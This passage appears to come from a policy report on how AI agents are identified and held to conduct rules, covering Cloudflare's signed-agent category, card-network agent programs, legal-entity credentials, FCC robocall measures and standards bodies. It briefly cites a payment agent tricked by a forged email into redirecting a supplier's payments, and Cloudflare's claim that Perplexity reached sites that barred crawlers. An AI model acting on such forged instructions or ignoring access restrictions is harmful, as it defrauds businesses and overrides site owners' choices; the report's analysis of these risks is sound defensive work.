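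Tests are better at catching faulty agents than dishonest owners. A test could reveal that the payment agent would change a supplier's bank details in response to a forged email, but it would be less likely to reveal that the owner planned to give the agent new instructions in the fourth week. A developer whose agent fails can normally fix it and try again, but an audit costs far more than a domain name. Hobbyists would probably go without an audit, and an owner who wanted to stay anonymous would at least have to trust the auditor.

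#### Admission rules

Companies that receive agents' requests can set their own conditions. Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites, introduced a category for signed agents in August 2025. These agents identify themselves with cryptographic signatures, and each website can decide whether to allow them.

Earlier that month, Cloudflare had also removed the AI search company Perplexity from its list of verified bots over Perplexity's conduct. Cloudflare had set up new websites with instructions for all crawlers to stay out, and reported that Perplexity could still answer questions about their contents. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had misidentified some of the traffic and confused a user's assistant with a crawler. Cloudflare had gathered the evidence, made the decision and carried it out. No outside body could settle the dispute, so the two companies argued about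 it on their blogs.

Card networks admit agents through their own programs. Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025 and Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol that October, both meant to let merchants recognize approved shopping agents. The networks also have long-established procedures for disputed payments, in which banks examine evidence from the buyer and the merchant. Together, these programs and procedures are probably the best existing combination of identity and recourse, but they cover only card payments, and the payment agent sent its stolen money to bank accounts.

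A small developer may have to satisfy Cloudflare, two card networks and every large customer separately. Someone who won't give a name is unlikely to get into a payment program, though a website can still choose to admit unsigned agents.

#### Credentials for legal entities

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the company reference numbers that the Agent Name Service optionally accepts. It also offers a digitally signed version that a company can use to show that an agent acts on its behalf. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a GLEIF paper about using these credentials for agents' payments. The credentials are meant to show who sent an agent, what it may do and for how long. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) reports that GLEIF and others are also working on ways for humans to approve what agents do.

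The organization that issues the number checks company records, and nobody judges conduct. An appeal would be about whether the company exists and its details are correct. The FCC has asked whether phone companies should use the same system to check each other, and one trade group praised it for keeping fees affordable. But the system is designed for organizations, so a hobbyist who builds an agent generally can't get a number.

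A legal-entity number also wouldn't stop someone from setting up 40 companies. The questions the FCC proposes to ask phone companies would help more with that. Each company would name everyone who owns at least 10 percent of it and say whether its leaders, or other companies they have run, have been investigated in the past five years. An agent registry could ask the same questions before admitting agents that handle large payments. The answers would be sensitive, so the FCC proposes to keep the owners' contact details out of its public database.

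### What the standards bodies cover

NIST's first project on agent identity covers only agents inside a company. It could help a firm find out which agent changed a bank account number, but it sets no rule against changing one.

At the IETF's November meeting, which included the AUDIT session on tracing agents' actions, two established working groups also discussed identification. One works on OAuth, a widely used system for granting software access, and the other on identifying programs that run across several systems. Flanagan reports that they discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it. This matters when an agent creates subagents, because a service may need to block one copy without blocking them all. Neither discussion was about whether an agent behaves well. Sharif's framework covers trust, but it is one person's draft, not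 an IETF standard.

The UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) maintains X.509, the certificate format used for websites and signed phone calls. Like DNSid, X.509 sets no rules for how certificate holders behave.

These bodies have good reasons not to set rules for conduct. Engineers can agree on a signature format without agreeing on what counts as a deceptive sales pitch, and the IETF has no power to fine people who break such rules.

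### Does anyone supply the missing rules?

Supporters of neutral identity layers reply that this division of labor is intentional and that conduct rules can be added on top, as happened in the telephone network. The FCC built its database and its call-tracing requirement on top of the signatures, and CyberScoop reports that the agency plans to publish a scorecard of how well phone companies deal with robocalls. But the large removals came four years after the signing deadline, and they depended on a law that binds every phone company, including those that would rather keep accepting an offender's calls.

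Rules for agents exist only in some settings. Cloudflare can apply them for the websites that use it, card networks for card payments, and auditors for agent owners who volunteer. A manufacturing firm may fall outside all three if it hires an unknown payment agent by exchanging messages and lets it send bank transfers.

Many services don't yet check identity at all. In April 2026 Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to tools and data, and found that 99.4 percent had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or protection against replayed messages. Sharif is promoting a design to fix this, and some of the servers may handle nothing sensitive. But owners of servers without these protections can't enforce conduct rules against particular agents, because they can't reliably tell one agent from another.

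Agents also lack an equivalent of the Industry Traceback Group, which traces suspicious calls from one phone company to the next. After the theft, the manufacturing firm could complain to its bank, the police and perhaps a registrar, but none of them has a duty to warn the next firm that looks up the agent. The scoring services planned around the Agent Name Service are optional.
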